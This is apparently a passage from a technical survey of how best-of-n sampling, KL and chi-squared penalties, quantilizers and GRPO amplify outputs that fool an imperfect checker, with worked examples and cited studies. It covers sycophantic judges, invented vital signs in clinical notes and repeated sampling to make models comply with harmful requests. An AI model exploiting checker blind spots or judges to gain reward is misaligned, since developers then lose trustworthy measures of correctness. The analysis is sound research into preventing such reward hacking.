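As in the two-difficulty example, prompts in a real benchmark vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of attempts on average across 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solves only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model gives limited help because the models tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B's success rates have a correlation of 0.80 with Llama's, and each model solves the same 38 problems in less than 5% of attempts.

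Real benchmarks often have a long tail of ever harder prompts instead of two clear groups. The evidence comes from coverage, the share of prompts with at least one correct output in n samples. For a single prompt with success rate p, the chance of no correct output is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. But averaged over a benchmark, the share of prompts left unsolved often falls only as a power of n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by proving that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls in proportion to n^(−γ) exactly when the density of prompts with success rate p is proportional to p^(γ−1) near p = 0.

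Intuitively, the prompts still unsolved after n draws are mostly those with p below about 1/n, and the share of such prompts is proportional to n^(−γ). The typical number of draws a prompt needs, about 1/p, is therefore heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the Pythia models' results on MATH problems and in repeated attempts to make several leading models comply with harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget. It therefore had no tail of very hard prompts, and the share of requests it had not yet complied with fell faster than any power law.

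A long tail has an unwelcome consequence for anyone improving a checker. In an invented case with γ = 0.5, the share of prompts with a below x is √x, so 10% of prompts have a below 0.01 and 1% have a below 0.0001. With a perfect checker, about 9% of prompts are unsolved after 100 draws and 0.9% after 10,000. Now give every prompt a blind-spot mass of b = 0.001. The wrong share of results is 0.3% with one sample. As n grows, it tends to the average of b/(a + b), which here is

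√b · arctan(1/√b) ≈ 4.9%.

If better tests make b a hundred times smaller, this limit falls only about tenfold, to 0.5%. The prompts most at risk are those with a below b. Their share is √b, so this group becomes only ten times smaller, and most passes on the prompts that remain in it are still wrong.

Wrong passes also change the shape of the measured curve. If b = 0.001 on every prompt, no prompt has a pass rate below 0.001, so the share of prompts without a pass falls exponentially once n is well above 1,000. A plot of passes would climb faster than a power law, as Llama 3 8B's did. Such a curve can mean that no prompt was especially hard, or that the checker accepted wrong outputs on the hard ones.

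### Rare passes as training data

Developers also train on passing outputs, and a larger n then brings harder prompts into the training set. *Mining or Synthesis?* studied this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. In each of four rounds, the model wrote n solutions to each of 40,000 problems. Passing solutions served as the preferred outputs and failing solutions as the rejected ones. A problem with no passes contributed no pairs, so raising n from 2 to 16 added problems that the model rarely passed.

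For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.7% after training with n = 2, 21.1% with n = 4, 20.6% with n = 8 and 20.7% with n = 16. The paper attributes the decline to lucky guesses among the preferred solutions. But the number of training pairs also rose, from 5,246 to 16,241, and more pairs mean more updates to the model. With 5,000 pairs at every n, accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%. The decline also did not appear in other models. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B and barely changed for Qwen3-8B. The paper also derives a lower bound on the KL divergence needed to learn from rare passes. This bound grows with n even if the checker is perfect.

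In another experiment, the researchers gave the checker a blind spot by changing 20% of the answer keys to "0", so that it accepted 0 and rejected the true answer on those problems. Llama produced an output matching a false key in 4.3% of cases with n = 2 and 28.1% with n = 16. Yet accuracy with n = 16 barely changed between the first and fourth rounds, from 19.5% to 19.1%, while accuracy with n = 2 fell from 20.0% to 12.7%. The larger n also produced about four times as many training pairs (14,823 against 3,722), which may have made up for the extra wrong ones.

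## The KL cost of making a rare output common

Raising the probability of a rare output takes at least a certain amount of KL divergence. To find the minimum, sort the outputs into those in the blind spot and the rest. Suppose the base policy puts probability b on the blind spot and the new policy π puts q there. The total divergence then splits exactly into three terms:

KL(π‖π0) = [q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))] + q·KL_in + (1 − q)·KL_out.

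KL_in compares how the two policies share out probability among the outputs inside the blind spot, and KL_out does the same for the outputs outside it. Neither can be negative, so

KL(π‖π0) ≥ q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality: replacing each outcome with a summary of it, here "in the blind spot" or "not", can never increase the divergence between two distributions. The bound is also achievable. A policy meets it exactly by multiplying every probability inside the blind spot by q/b and every other probability by (1 − q)/(1 − b). The minimum costs, in nats, are:

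| New probability of the blind spot (q) | b = 10⁻² | b = 10⁻⁴ | b = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 7.96 | 12.11 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 9.21 | 13.82 |

The KL needed to reach a given q grows only logarithmically as b shrinks. If b is a hundred times smaller, reaching the same q takes about 4.6q more nats. At q = 1 this is ln(1/b), so a budget of K nats can make any event certain if its base probability is at least e^(−K). Ten nats are enough for an event that happens once in 22,000 samples. One nat is enough to raise the two-entry list in the leap-year example from one output in 10,000 to 15.5% of outputs.

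These figures are for whole outputs. The KL divergence of an output is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 9.2 nats over 200 tokens averages 0.046 nats per token. Someone who looked only at the per-token figure could easily think the model had changed very little.

The formula does not depend on whether the output is correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* applies the same bound to correct solutions that appear once in N samples. Raising such a solution to probability q requires a KL divergence of roughly q ln N − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is at most about 0.69. A KL budget large enough for a model to learn a rare correct solution is therefore also large enough for it to learn an equally rare wrong one. The budget can keep blind-spot outputs rare only if they start out much rarer than the correct outputs the developer wants.

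### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the model alone, but the outputs it returns have their own distribution, which can be compared with π0. Suppose first that scores are continuous, so that no two samples tie. For any output, let u be the share of base-policy outputs that score lower. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The log-ratio of new to old probability is therefore ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under the new density, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

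KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound when a model has finitely many possible outputs and each has a different score. Many papers have used it as an exact value for language models. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound from the data-processing inequality and extends it to tied scores, which covers a selector that breaks ties at random.

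The formula is accurate as long as the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 100 samples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most about 0.02 nats. But if the top-scoring output has probability ε, the error is at least about ln(nε) for large n, which grows without limit as n increases. Large errors are likelier with short answers, which a model may repeat many times.

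With a pass/fail checker, nearly every comparison is a tie. Suppose the selector returns a random passing sample, or a random failing one if nothing passes. It then changes the total probability of passes and fails, but not the proportions within either group. Its divergence is exactly the minimum needed to raise the pass rate from s to 1 − (1 − s)^n. This cannot exceed ln(1/s), the divergence needed to make a pass certain. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1, and the true divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the selector draws.

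The formula gives 3.62 nats at 100 samples for all three leap-year models. The true values are 2.59 nats for the weak model, 0.60 for the middling model and 0.03 for the strong one. The formula overstates the strong model's change more than a hundredfold. That model's programs nearly always pass, so choosing among them changes very little.

### Why samples and nats are not interchangeable

Suppose that b = 10⁻⁴ and the scorer ranks blind-spot outputs above all others. Best-of-1,000 then returns a blind-spot output whenever it draws one, which happens 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 5.9 nats. A trained policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats, all of it used to raise the probability of the blind spot, produces blind-spot outputs 71% of the time.

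Best-of-n can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance that a given output appears among n samples is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore cannot raise the probability of any output, or any group of outputs, more than n-fold, which limits the blind spot to 10% in this case. A KL budget sets no such limit, because it caps only the average log-ratio between the trained and base policies. The trained policy raises the blind spot's probability about 7,070-fold, so the log-ratio is ln 7,070, or 8.9 nats, on the 71% of outputs that fall in the blind spot. The other 29% are less likely than before, so their log-ratios are negative and bring the average down to 5.9 nats.

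Best-of-1,000 also uses little of its divergence on the blind spot. Raising the blind spot's share of outputs from 0.01% to 9.5% requires only 0.56 nats, the minimum for any policy. If the scorer makes fine distinctions, the other 5.3 nats come from favouring higher-scoring outputs among those outside the blind spot and, to a lesser extent, among those inside it. If the scorer instead gave every output outside the blind spot one score and every output inside it another, the total would be 0.56 nats.

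Reaching 71% by sampling would take about 12,300 draws, or 8.4 nats by the formula. A sampling experiment that went well at 5.9 nats is therefore weak evidence that a training run with the same KL divergence will be safe.

### Capping the ratio of new to old probability

A developer can impose the same kind of limit on any policy by requiring that π(y) ≤ R·π0(y) for every output y. Adding this up over the blind spot gives

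q ≤ Rb.

Capping the probability ratio at R also limits KL divergence to ln R, since an average log-ratio cannot exceed the largest one. But limiting KL divergence to ln R does not keep every ratio at or below R, as the trained policy in the comparison shows.

The quantilizer is a policy of this kind. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picking at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 1/R, every action in it becomes R times as likely as before. Taylor proved that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds for any measure of harm that is never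 negative, including harm that the utility function ignores.

Quantilizers also achieve the highest expected utility of any policy that raises no action's probability more than R-fold. They multiply the probabilities of the best actions by R and drop the rest.

With a language model, a sampler can approximate this by drawing n outputs and returning one of the top k at random. The chance of returning a given output is then at most n/k times its base probability. Choosing at random from the top 100 of 10,000 outputs can raise a probability at most 100-fold, compared with 10,000-fold for best-of-10,000.

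Soft best-of-n uses all the samples, returning each with a probability proportional to e^(λ·score). For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence is at most

ln[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ))].

The quantity in square brackets also caps the ratio, because it is the largest factor by which the rule can favour an output that scores 1 when all the others score 0. It stays below e^λ no matter how many samples the rule draws. With λ = 2 and 1,000 samples, it is 7.3, so a base probability of 0.01% could rise to at most 0.07%.

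A ratio cap keeps an output rare only if it is already rare under the base policy, because Rb is small only if b is small. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because ratios multiply. If a policy may double the probability of each of 20 successive choices, it can make the whole sequence about a million times more likely. For a language model, the cap therefore has to apply to the complete output, since a cap of 2 on each token would allow the same increase within 20 tokens.

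### Capping the average ratio

Chi-squared divergence is a compromise between capping the largest ratio and capping the average log-ratio. It is based on the average ratio under the new policy,

C = Σ π(y)²/π0(y),

which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call the coverage. C is 1 if the policy has not changed. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, or half of that in some papers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs inside the blind spot contribute at least q²/b to C. Therefore

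q ≤ √(bC).

Under this chi-squared cap, the C needed to make an event common grows in proportion to the event's rarity. Raising an event to 50% needs C of about 2,500 if its base probability is 10⁻⁴, and about 250,000 if it is 10⁻⁶. The same two changes need a KL divergence of 3.9 and 6.2 nats. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that KL penalizes the log-ratio linearly, while chi-squared penalizes it exponentially.

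Mroueh also shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so for 1,000 samples C is at most about 500. Best-of-1,000 can therefore be compared with other policies that stay within its limit on each measure. The table gives the highest probability that the blind spot can reach.

| | b = 10⁻⁴ | b = 10⁻⁶ | b = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000, with the blind spot ranked top | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
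| Any policy with no ratio above 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Any policy with C ≤ 500 | 22% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Any policy with KL ≤ 5.9 nats | 71% | 48% | 36% |

Making the blind spot 10,000 times rarer cuts the limit by a factor of 10,000 under the ratio cap and 100 under the cap on C, but only 2 under the KL budget. Improving the checker to shrink its blind spot therefore helps much less if KL is the only restraint.

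### What the caps cost in reward

Any cap that limits wrong outputs also limits correct ones. A ratio cap of R limits the pass rate to Rs, and a cap on C limits it to √(sC). If the weak leap-year model's probabilities can rise at most tenfold, it can pass at most 13% of the time. At that limit, if correct outputs and wrong outputs that pass rise by the same factor, they make up 10% and 3% of all outputs. The model can pass every time only if R is at least 77.

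The caps differ more in how probable they let the blind spot become when each is just loose enough to allow good performance. Take a prompt with a = 1% and b = 0.01%. A policy that always returns a correct, accepted output requires R = 100, C = 100 or a KL budget of 4.6 nats. At these settings, the blind spot's probability could reach at most 1% under the ratio cap, 10% under the chi-squared cap and 57% under the KL budget. If a and b were equal, all three would let it reach 100%.

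Suppose the developer sets a penalty instead of a cap and charges β for each unit of (C − 1)/2, the convention that Huang, Block and colleagues use. For a pass/fail checker, the best pass rate is then

s + s(1 − s)/β,

up to a maximum of 1. At β = 0.1, the weak model would pass only about 14% of the time, and it would pass every time only if β were no larger than s. This is a heavy price on a prompt where most passes are correct but passes are rare.

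A KL penalty is much more permissive than one that combines KL with chi-squared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the largest ratio each allows between an output's probability under the trained model and under the reference model, for rewards between 0 and 1. If β is the penalty's weight, the KL penalty allows a ratio of about e^(1/β), and the combined penalty about 1 + 1/β, give or take a constant factor. At β = 0.1, these are 22,000 and 11. The paper also gives an example in which, whatever the value of β, a KL penalty either allows too much overoptimization or is too conservative.

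The 2025 paper by Huang, Block and colleagues turns this trade-off into a guarantee. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on outputs from the base policy, and let C* be the coverage of some good policy that serves as a benchmark. With a chi-squared penalty, the gold reward falls short of the benchmark's by at most a constant times

√(C*ε²) + βC* + ε²/β.

The term βC* is the reward lost because the penalty restricts the policy, and ε²/β is the harm from exploiting the scorer's errors. A larger β increases the first and reduces the second. The best choice of β leaves a shortfall of about √(C*ε²), and in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For best-of-n, the scorer's errors contribute √(nε²), which grows with the number of samples.

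For a checker that accepts every correct output, ε² is b. A policy that returns only correct outputs, in their original proportions, has C* = 1/a. The shortfall is then guaranteed to be at most of order √(b/a), which is useful only if the blind spot is much rarer than correct outputs. Choosing at random among the outputs that pass does better, since a fraction b/s of them are wrong. The chi-squared penalty is therefore more useful with a graded score, where the highest-scoring outputs may be the wrong ones.

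Huang and colleagues also found a way to apply the penalty without training the model. For a chosen β, their method draws samples, uses their scores to estimate a threshold, and then accepts each further sample with a probability that rises the further its score lies above the threshold. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a learned reward model as the scorer. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell. Their method's accuracy did not fall, because β limits how strongly it favours high scores, however many samples it draws.

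For training, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gold reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the base policy. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

gold gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))].

For the middling leap-year model, r is 0.90. If the probabilities of all passing outputs are raised equally until the model always passes, C − 1 is 0.82. The bound then guarantees an accuracy gain of at least 29 percentage points, and the actual gain is 41 points. If a policy moved half of its outputs to a blind spot with b = 10⁻⁴, C would be about 2,500 and the bound would not guarantee any gain in accuracy.

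The experimental evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties for language models is thin. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. These results also use the penalty strengths that gave the highest gold reward, which a developer with only the small reward model could not have identified. Across the paper's five test environments, however, chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

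### Budgets averaged over many prompts

So far the budget has applied to a single prompt, but in training it usually applies to the average KL divergence over a set of prompts, as in Mroueh's statement of the problem. An average of 0.1 nats, spread evenly, could raise an error with b = 10⁻⁴ to about 2.3% of outputs on each prompt. The same average also allows 9.2 nats on about 1.1% of the prompts if the model doesn't change on the others. In a training set of 10,000 prompts, that is enough to make the error certain on 108 of them.

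Whether training uses the KL budget this way depends on how much reward it gains per nat. Raising the pass rate on a prompt from 50% to 100% takes 0.69 nats, which is a gain of 0.72 in reward per nat. Raising it from 0.01% to 100% gains only 0.11 per nat. An optimizer with a small budget therefore gains most from prompts the model already passes fairly often. Once the model passes those prompts nearly every time, training can raise the average reward further only by making rare passes common on the hard prompts, where a pass is more likely to be wrong.

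An average chi-squared budget is harder to concentrate on a few prompts. If the average of C − 1 is 0.1, the budget can make an error of probability 10⁻⁴ certain on only one prompt in 100,000. A ratio cap can't be pooled across prompts, since it applies separately to every output on every prompt.

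## The best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is pass or fail

On one prompt, the net reward of a policy π under a KL penalty β is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for output y and both sums run over all outputs. The policy that maximizes this has a simple formula. Multiply each base probability by e^(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z = Σ π0(y) e^(r(y)/β), so that the probabilities add up to 1:

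π*(y) = π0(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing r(y) as β ln e^(r(y)/β) and moving it inside the logarithm turns the net reward into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is better than every other policy.

This formula is usually called exponential tilting. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory in the 2000s. For language models, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Mroueh notes that a cap on KL divergence leads to the same formula; the size of the cap determines β.

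### What a pass/fail reward does to the odds

When the reward is 0 or 1, tilting multiplies the probability of every passing output by e^(1/β) and that of every failing output by 1, before dividing by Z. The odds of passing therefore become

e^(1/β) · s/(1 − s).

The factor e^(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. Halving β squares it.

The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, whether or not the output is correct, so the share of passing outputs that are wrong stays at b/s for every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. As β approaches 0, the failing outputs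 disappear and the passing ones remain in their original proportions. A selector that keeps drawing from π0 until something passes has the same output distribution as this limit, so the precision ceiling of a/s applies to the tilted policy too.

Tilting by a pass/fail reward also cannot lower accuracy on a prompt if the checker accepts a larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones. Let T and F be its true and false positive rates on samples from π0. If it always gives the same output the same verdict, the odds of a correct output change by a factor of

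[1 + T(e^(1/β) − 1)] / [1 + F(e^(1/β) − 1)],

which is above 1 whenever T is above F. On a hard prompt, most of the change may still consist of wrong outputs that pass replacing wrong outputs that fail. The model is then no less accurate than before, but its errors no longer show up as failures.

### A small change in β, a large change in behaviour

Suppose one sample in 10,000 passes, so s = 10⁻⁴. At β = 0.2, the best policy passes 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it passes 69% of the time. Its KL divergence from π0 rises from 0.06 to 5.7 nats. Passing becomes more likely than failing when

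1/β > ln((1 − s)/s).

To reach some other pass rate μ, add ln(μ/(1 − μ)) to the right-hand side.

| Base pass rate (s) | β for a 10% pass rate | β for 50% | β for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.417 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.143 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

The change is abrupt because each extra percentage point of pass rate adds about the same amount of KL. At s = 10⁻⁴, the next point adds 0.070 nats when the pass rate is 10%, 0.092 nats when it is 50% and 0.114 nats when it is 90%. Every point adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If β is low enough for the tenth point's reward to exceed its KL penalty, a slightly lower β makes the same true of almost all the others.

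If nearly all passing outputs are wrong, b is almost equal to s, and the threshold is the β at which a blind-spot output becomes the model's usual answer. If better tests make these outputs a hundred times rarer, the threshold falls only from 0.109 to 0.072.

A developer normally uses one β for all prompts, but its effect depends on each prompt's pass rate. At β = 0.1, passes outnumber failures on any prompt where π0 passes more than about once in 22,000 samples. In the invented set of prompts used earlier, half are easy (a = 0.5) and half are hard (a = 0.0001), with b = 0.001 on both. The best policies for that set behave as follows:

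| β | Pass rate, easy prompts | Pass rate, hard prompts | Correct and accepted, all prompts | Wrong and accepted, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.1% | 0.1% | 25.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 0.3% | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.8% | 44.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 14.0% | 50.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 54.3% | 43.8% |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 4 percentage points of correct outputs and 37 points of wrong ones.

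Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it, because the same β produces different pass rates for different base models. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. This works only if the developer can estimate s, the base policy's pass rate. For a prompt with s = 10⁻⁴, a few hundred samples will usually contain no passes.

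The threshold also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), averages the log-ratio under the base policy instead of the new one, so rare outputs carry almost no weight. If passes are rare under the base policy, reaching a pass rate of μ requires a divergence of about −ln(1 − μ) nats, however rare they were. The formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for this penalty implies that the best pass rate is about 1 − β. At β = 0.1 this is 90%, whether s is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. They note that some methods, including GRPO, may have estimated the forward divergence by accident.

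### Adding a graded score to the pass/fail reward

Developers often want more than a pass. They may also reward speed or brevity, or add a judge's rating of style. Suppose a failing output still earns 0, but a passing one earns 1 plus a graded score. If wrong passes score Δ higher than correct ones, tilting multiplies the odds of a wrong pass against a correct one by

e^(Δ/β).

At Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 148. For the model that writes correct programs 97% of the time and the two-entry list once in 10,000 samples, the list makes up about 0.01% of passes at any β under a plain pass/fail reward. If the list earns an extra 0.5 for being short, its share is 1.5% at β = 0.1 and 69% at β = 0.05. It becomes more common than the correct programs when β falls below Δ/ln(a/b), which is 0.054 here.

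GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a score difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The list would become more likely than the correct programs with a score advantage of only 0.009, so a brevity bonus worth 1% of the reward for passing would be enough.

When scores vary within each group, the factor is the average of e^(score/β) over wrong passes divided by the same average over correct passes. At low β, the highest scores dominate both averages. A few wrong programs with very high scores can then matter more than either group's typical score, as they do when a selector picks the highest-scoring of many samples.

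*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) illustrates how easily a developer can overlook this. It describes a bonus for answers whose training gradients resemble those of expert solutions, and gives it only to answers that pass a checker. This gate is meant to ensure that the bonus never rewards an incorrect answer, but it does so only if the checker accepts no incorrect answers. If the checker accepts some, the bonus can favour them or count against them, depending on the sign of Δ. A bonus that correct answers tend to receive would shrink the blind spot's share by the same exponential factor.

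A judge that scores outputs without a gate has the same effect. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that scores bad outputs γ higher than good ones. If bad outputs have probability ε under the base model, they make up more than half of the best policy's outputs when 1/β exceeds (1/γ) ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is the pass/fail threshold with the reward of 1 replaced by γ.

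They also computed the tilt exactly for a set of trivia questions, without any training. A user expressed belief in a wrong answer, and Qwen3.8-27B could give only that answer or the correct one. It gave the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At β = 0.25, the best policy under the judge's scores gave the wrong answer 37.7% of the time.

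Correcting the judge with human labels helps only if the labels cover the outputs that tilting promotes. Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever they had a label. When they labelled 256 answers sampled from the base model, the tilted policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the labelled answers were correct. When they instead sampled from a distribution that gives more weight to outputs that tilting could make common, half of the labelled answers were wrong, and the policy's error rate fell to 2.1%.

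Actual training gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness, giving credit for recorded vital signs even when they were invented. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the reweighted distribution.

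### When the verdict itself is noisy

Some checkers may pass an output on one run and fail it on another. Training then maximizes the average verdict, so r(y) is the probability that output y passes. A difference between two outputs' chances of passing has the same effect as a difference in score.

Suppose the correct leap-year programs sometimes exceed a time limit and pass only 90% of the time, while the two-entry list always passes, giving the list an advantage of Δ = 0.1. The list's odds relative to the correct programs rise 2.7-fold at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 they rise 22,026-fold, and the list makes up about 69% of the two combined. Filtering, which draws from π0 until something passes, would raise the same odds by a factor of only 1/0.9, or 1.11. With noisy verdicts, the tilted policy no longer approaches the filtered one as β falls, because filtering weights each output by its chance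 of passing, while tilting weights it by e raised to the power of that chance divided by β.

The same exponential can also help when the checker's errors are purely random, so that every correct output passes with probability T and every wrong one with probability F. Tilting then multiplies the odds of a correct output against a wrong one by e^((T − F)/β). For a poor checker with T = 0.7 and F = 0.5, returning the first output that passes multiplies these odds by 1.4, while tilting at β = 0.02 multiplies them by 22,026. With a low enough β, a policy could become almost perfectly accurate using a checker that is only slightly better than chance.

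Statisticians call T − F Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find that its sign also decides the outcome in their mathematical model of GRPO with a KL penalty. The share of wrong outputs settles below its starting value if T is above F, above it if T is below F, and at that value if they are equal. These results require every wrong output to have the same chance of passing. At low β, a single kind of wrong output that passes more reliably than the correct ones is enough to reverse the benefit.

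### GRPO as a sequence of tilts

GRPO's advantages depend on the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes with the pass rate. Mroueh (2025) works out the effect of this under a KL penalty in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

If the current policy passes with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it makes the gap between the advantage of a pass and that of a fail 1/√(p(1 − p)), where the plain reward has a gap of 1. Now suppose that each round of training finds the exact best policy for the current advantages, with the penalty still measured from π0. Each round is then a tilt of π0, and the pass rate after round n satisfies

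pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = [s/(1 − s)] · exp(1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The previous round affects the new policy only through its pass rate.

The formula is the same as before, except that β is multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of at most one half, so GRPO's penalty is never stronger than an ordinary KL penalty at about half the stated β, and it is far weaker when passes are rare. With s = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1, an ordinary KL penalty lets the pass rate rise to only 0.027%. The standard deviation in this case is about 0.01, so GRPO's first exact update is roughly a tilt at β = 0.01, which raises the pass rate to practically 100%.

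If the sequence converges, its limit is a fixed point, a pass rate that the formula maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above s. The exponent is always positive, so each update gives better odds of passing than π0 had. But the sequence does not always converge. With s = 0.001, β = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the pass rate is 35% after the first update, 0.15% after the second and 14% after the third. When passes are rare, each one has a large advantage, so the pass rate jumps. The advantage then shrinks, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward π0.

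Mroueh calls p the probability of success, but the proof requires only that the reward be 0 or 1, so success here means whatever the checker accepts. Correct and wrong passes get the same advantage in every round, so the wrong share of passes stays at b/s, and the blind spot's probability rises from b to b/s times the fixed point. On a prompt where the model never produces a correct answer, the theorem guarantees that wrong answers that pass will become more common.

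Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K at β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. As the formula predicts, success rates hardly changed on questions that the model never solved at the start. But the formula also predicts a final rate close to 100% for any question with a starting rate above one in a million. An average of 37.5% would fit this only if the starting rate had been practically zero on more than 60% of the questions. The average gap between actual and predicted rates shrank during training but levelled off above zero.

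### What changes when training is not exact

These results assume that training finds the exact optimum, that the model can represent any distribution over outputs, and that each prompt has its own policy. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and the first result to fail is that the mix of correct and wrong passes stays fixed.

At low β, the objective only slightly favours that mix. A policy that writes only the two-entry list is 9.2 nats from π0, so at β = 0.001 its penalty is 0.009 and its net reward is about 0.991, against almost exactly 1 for the best policy. If imperfect training leaves a model writing correct programs but failing 2% of the time, always writing the list would score higher. With no KL penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, whether its outputs are all correct or all wrong, and the path training takes determines which one it reaches.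 In the model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse, without a penalty the most common type of correct solution eventually displaces all the others, although they all earn the same reward.

Mroueh also bounds the effect of inexact updates. If the errors in all the rounds add up to at most δ in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event), the final pass rate is within 2δ of the fixed point. This bound is weak for rare outputs. An error of 0.01 hardly affects a pass rate of 90%, but it could make a blind spot with a probability of 0.0001 a hundred times more common.

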